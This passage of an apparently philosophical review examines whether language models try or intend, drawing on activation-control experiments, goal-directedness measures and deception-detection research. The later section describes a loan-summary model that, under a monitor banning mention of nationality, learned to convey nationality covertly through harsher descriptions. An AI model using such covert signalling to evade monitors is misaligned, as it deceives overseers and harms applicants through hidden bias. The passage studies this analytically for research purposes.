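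Aoki and colleagues designed a stricter test. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence and to get as high a score as it could, without telling it what the score measured. In one set of sessions the score came from a small program that estimated, from the model's activations, how positive the sentence was. The model saw a new score after each repetition, and each session lasted 50 rounds. There were three conditions:

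- The score went up with the estimate, so an estimate of 70 earned 70 points.
- The score went down as the estimate went up, so an estimate of 70 earned 30 points.
- The score was random.

The estimates tended to rise in all three conditions, even when the scores were random, so a rise alone was not evidence of control. The researchers had to check whether the estimate ended up higher when positive activations earned points than when they lost points.

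Aoki and colleagues ran 120 such comparisons, covering four open models (models whose settings anyone can download), three sets of sentences, five layers and two measures. The measures were the estimate from the activations and the model's own answer when asked to classify the sentence. Forty-five comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction, but all the effects were small. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45, while the larger Qwen3-32B accounted for only 6. The researchers conclude that the models did not show reliable control. They add that a model could fail this test and still have the capacity, much as a person might fail to wiggle her ears one afternoon and learn to do it later.

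Even the positive results might not involve any steering. Because the estimates drifted upwards anyway, scores would tend to rise in the first condition and fall in the second. People tend to write more cheerfully about success than about failure, so a model might process a neutral sentence more cheerfully after a run of rising scores, which would produce the expected difference. This explanation could apply to the sentences that the researchers scored for positivity, which supplied 24 of the 45 significant results.

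In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by using 42 scores, most with no obvious connection to a sentence's meaning. On their scale, 100 points covers nearly the whole range of scores for ordinary sentences. They told models to raise or lower a score, and compared real scores with random ones.

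In Baldelli and colleagues' first experiment, five models wrote their own sentences. Compared with sessions that used random scores, Gemma-4-31B had moved its score 24 points in the instructed direction after 20 rounds, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its score 11 points. The other three models hardly moved theirs. The researchers then scored each model's sentences using a different model's activations. Gemma and Qwen moved those scores about as much as their own. So access to its own activations gave a model no clear advantage, and at least part of the success came from learning which sentences earned the right scores.

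This counts against the claim that the models controlled their activations directly, but it may help the case that they can try. Gemma used the feedback to move its scores up or down as instructed, and it did so by writing suitable sentences, much as Williams's man makes himself blush by imagining an embarrassing scene. On the object version, then, moving the score looks like something Gemma can pursue, at least indirectly. A sceptic could reply that Gemma only continued the pattern of the conversation, in which some sentences had been followed by better scores than others. That may be how Gemma did it, but we could also describe a person who learns from her scores that way.

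In the second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues fixed the sentence, as Aoki and colleagues had done, and tested ten models for 30 rounds. By the end, Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gap in score between the "raise the score" and "lower the score" instructions, at 1.8 points. The gap was 1.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 for Gemma-4-31B. For the other seven models, it was within 0.2 points of zero. In the two Qwen models, the gap opened within the first few rounds and remained. Telling these two models how the researchers computed the score made no difference.

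A person who could move her ears by only a fiftieth of their normal range would still have a capacity that most people lack. Similarly, even an effect of 1.8 points would matter on the agent version if it came from trying, but it is too early to say that it did. Baldelli and colleagues don't know how the scores affected the models' processing of the sentence, and they can't rule out that random scores influence a model differently depending on whether it is trying to raise or lower a score. If they do, the gap might be a response to the instruction and the displayed numbers, without any attempt to control the activations.

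### Using the capabilities one has

A model may be able to do every part of a job and still do the job badly. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) ask how far models use their capabilities towards a goal they are given. They point out that performance on a task mostly reflects capability, so they measure goal-directedness by comparing a model's performance with what its capabilities should allow.

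A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the idea. An agent has to choose the cheapest of five suppliers by looking up prices and adding delivery charges. Guessing would get 20 choices in 100 right. The evaluator tests the agent separately on looking up prices, adding and comparing, and works out that it should get 80 right if it uses these skills throughout. In fact it gets 50 right. It has achieved half of the improvement over guessing that was open to it:

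(50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5

A weaker agent whose skills should get it only 40 right might get exactly 40. Its goal-directedness would be (40 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 1, even though it chose the right supplier less often than the stronger agent. The measure also allows for degrees, unlike Harding and Sharadin's condition that a model "tried", which sorts outputs into those directed at the task and those that aren't.

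Everitt and colleagues applied their own measure of goal-directedness to models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. The models may have fallen short for reasons other than lack of effort. Combining several skills may take a further skill, which separate tests of each one would miss. Training may also have rewarded short answers, so that a plain request gets a quick reply where a long search would do better. An evaluator could check for this by wording the request differently.

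A high score would not prove that a model tries, either. A coin-sorting machine uses its full capacity to sort coins, so it would presumably score 1. The measure alone is therefore not relevant to either version of the endeavour condition. It becomes relevant to the object version if an evaluator also changes the goal, or the route to it, and the model's use of its skills changes to match.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes experiments of this kind. The researchers first tested their agent's basic abilities, because an agent that keeps failing may have the right goal but lack the ability to reach it. They then altered its surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, just as a person who can solve a maze should be able to solve its mirror image. It also coped when it had to achieve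 one thing to reach another. But goal-like features unrelated to the task affected its behaviour.

The agent's success in altered surroundings suggests that it was pursuing the goal rather than repeating memorised moves. This bears on the object version for that task and, if the pursuit was an endeavour, on the agent version too. Its sensitivity to irrelevant cues suggests that it was partly responding to features that usually accompany a goal. It may still have been trying, since people hurrying to find an exit can also follow the wrong signs.

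### Why attribution remains uncertain

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on a real security incident and attributed a motive to the AI agents involved. Attributing a motive goes beyond the record of what the agents did, because the same behaviour usually fits more than one goal.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. Researchers trained it on biased data, rewarding it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have been planning to get the information past the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly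 without planning anything. Smith and colleagues lean towards the habit, because the training was so narrow, but think only further investigation could determine which explanation is right.

They recommend changing the circumstances in ways that would change the behaviour under one explanation but not the other. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out and then plays in the garden. If the dog whines in exactly the same way when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. An investigator might tell the loan model that the second copy will see each applicant's nationality anyway. The model would then have no need for harsh language if it had been using it to pass on that information covertly, but would probably keep using it if it was only a habit. Like Ward and colleagues' test, this works only if the model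 believes what the investigator tells it.

Even if the harsh language were only a habit, the model might do other things by trying. The result would therefore be relevant to whether the model meets the object version for getting information past the monitor, but it could not show that the model fails the agent version.

Role-play makes it even harder to attribute intentions to a model. Smith and colleagues note that researchers often get a model to deceive by placing it in a fictional scenario, which makes it unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or following an instruction to play a part. An actor who plays Iago intends to deliver his lines, not to ruin Othello, and we can tell because he doesn't try to harm his colleague offstage. A chatbot has no offstage behavior to check. If someone asks whether it meant what it wrote, its answer is more text, which may also be part of the role.

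In conversation there is also no clear line between acting and speaking. A person who says "I'm checking the timetable" and then checks it has done two things, which we can compare. A chatbot without tools can only write the sentence, and text is usually all we can observe of a chatbot. Everyday language makes this easy to overlook. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) observe that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" suggests an intentional speaker. They recommend separating descriptions of what a system does from claims about the capacities behind it.

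When an agent has tools, it is easier to distinguish doing something from saying it, because we can check whether a file it reports deleting is gone. An agent that deletes a file while playing a villain has still deleted it. But the agent produces its request to delete the file as text, in the same way as it produces the villain's lines, so we can't tell from the missing file whether it was trying to delete it or just writing what a villain would do next. An investigator would have to see whether the agent checks that the file is gone, and what it does if the deletion fails.

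Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that no experiment of this kind could establish that a model has undertaken a commitment. On his view, being committed means having a place in a practice where others can challenge what one says and hold one to it. Results like Lindsey's concern only causes inside the model, and no behaviour, however impressive, would amount to having such a place. This is plausible for promises and assertions, which are made to other people, but less convincing for intentions. A man who privately decides to give up smoking is committed to doing it, in the sense that matters for intending, although nobody else can hold him to it.
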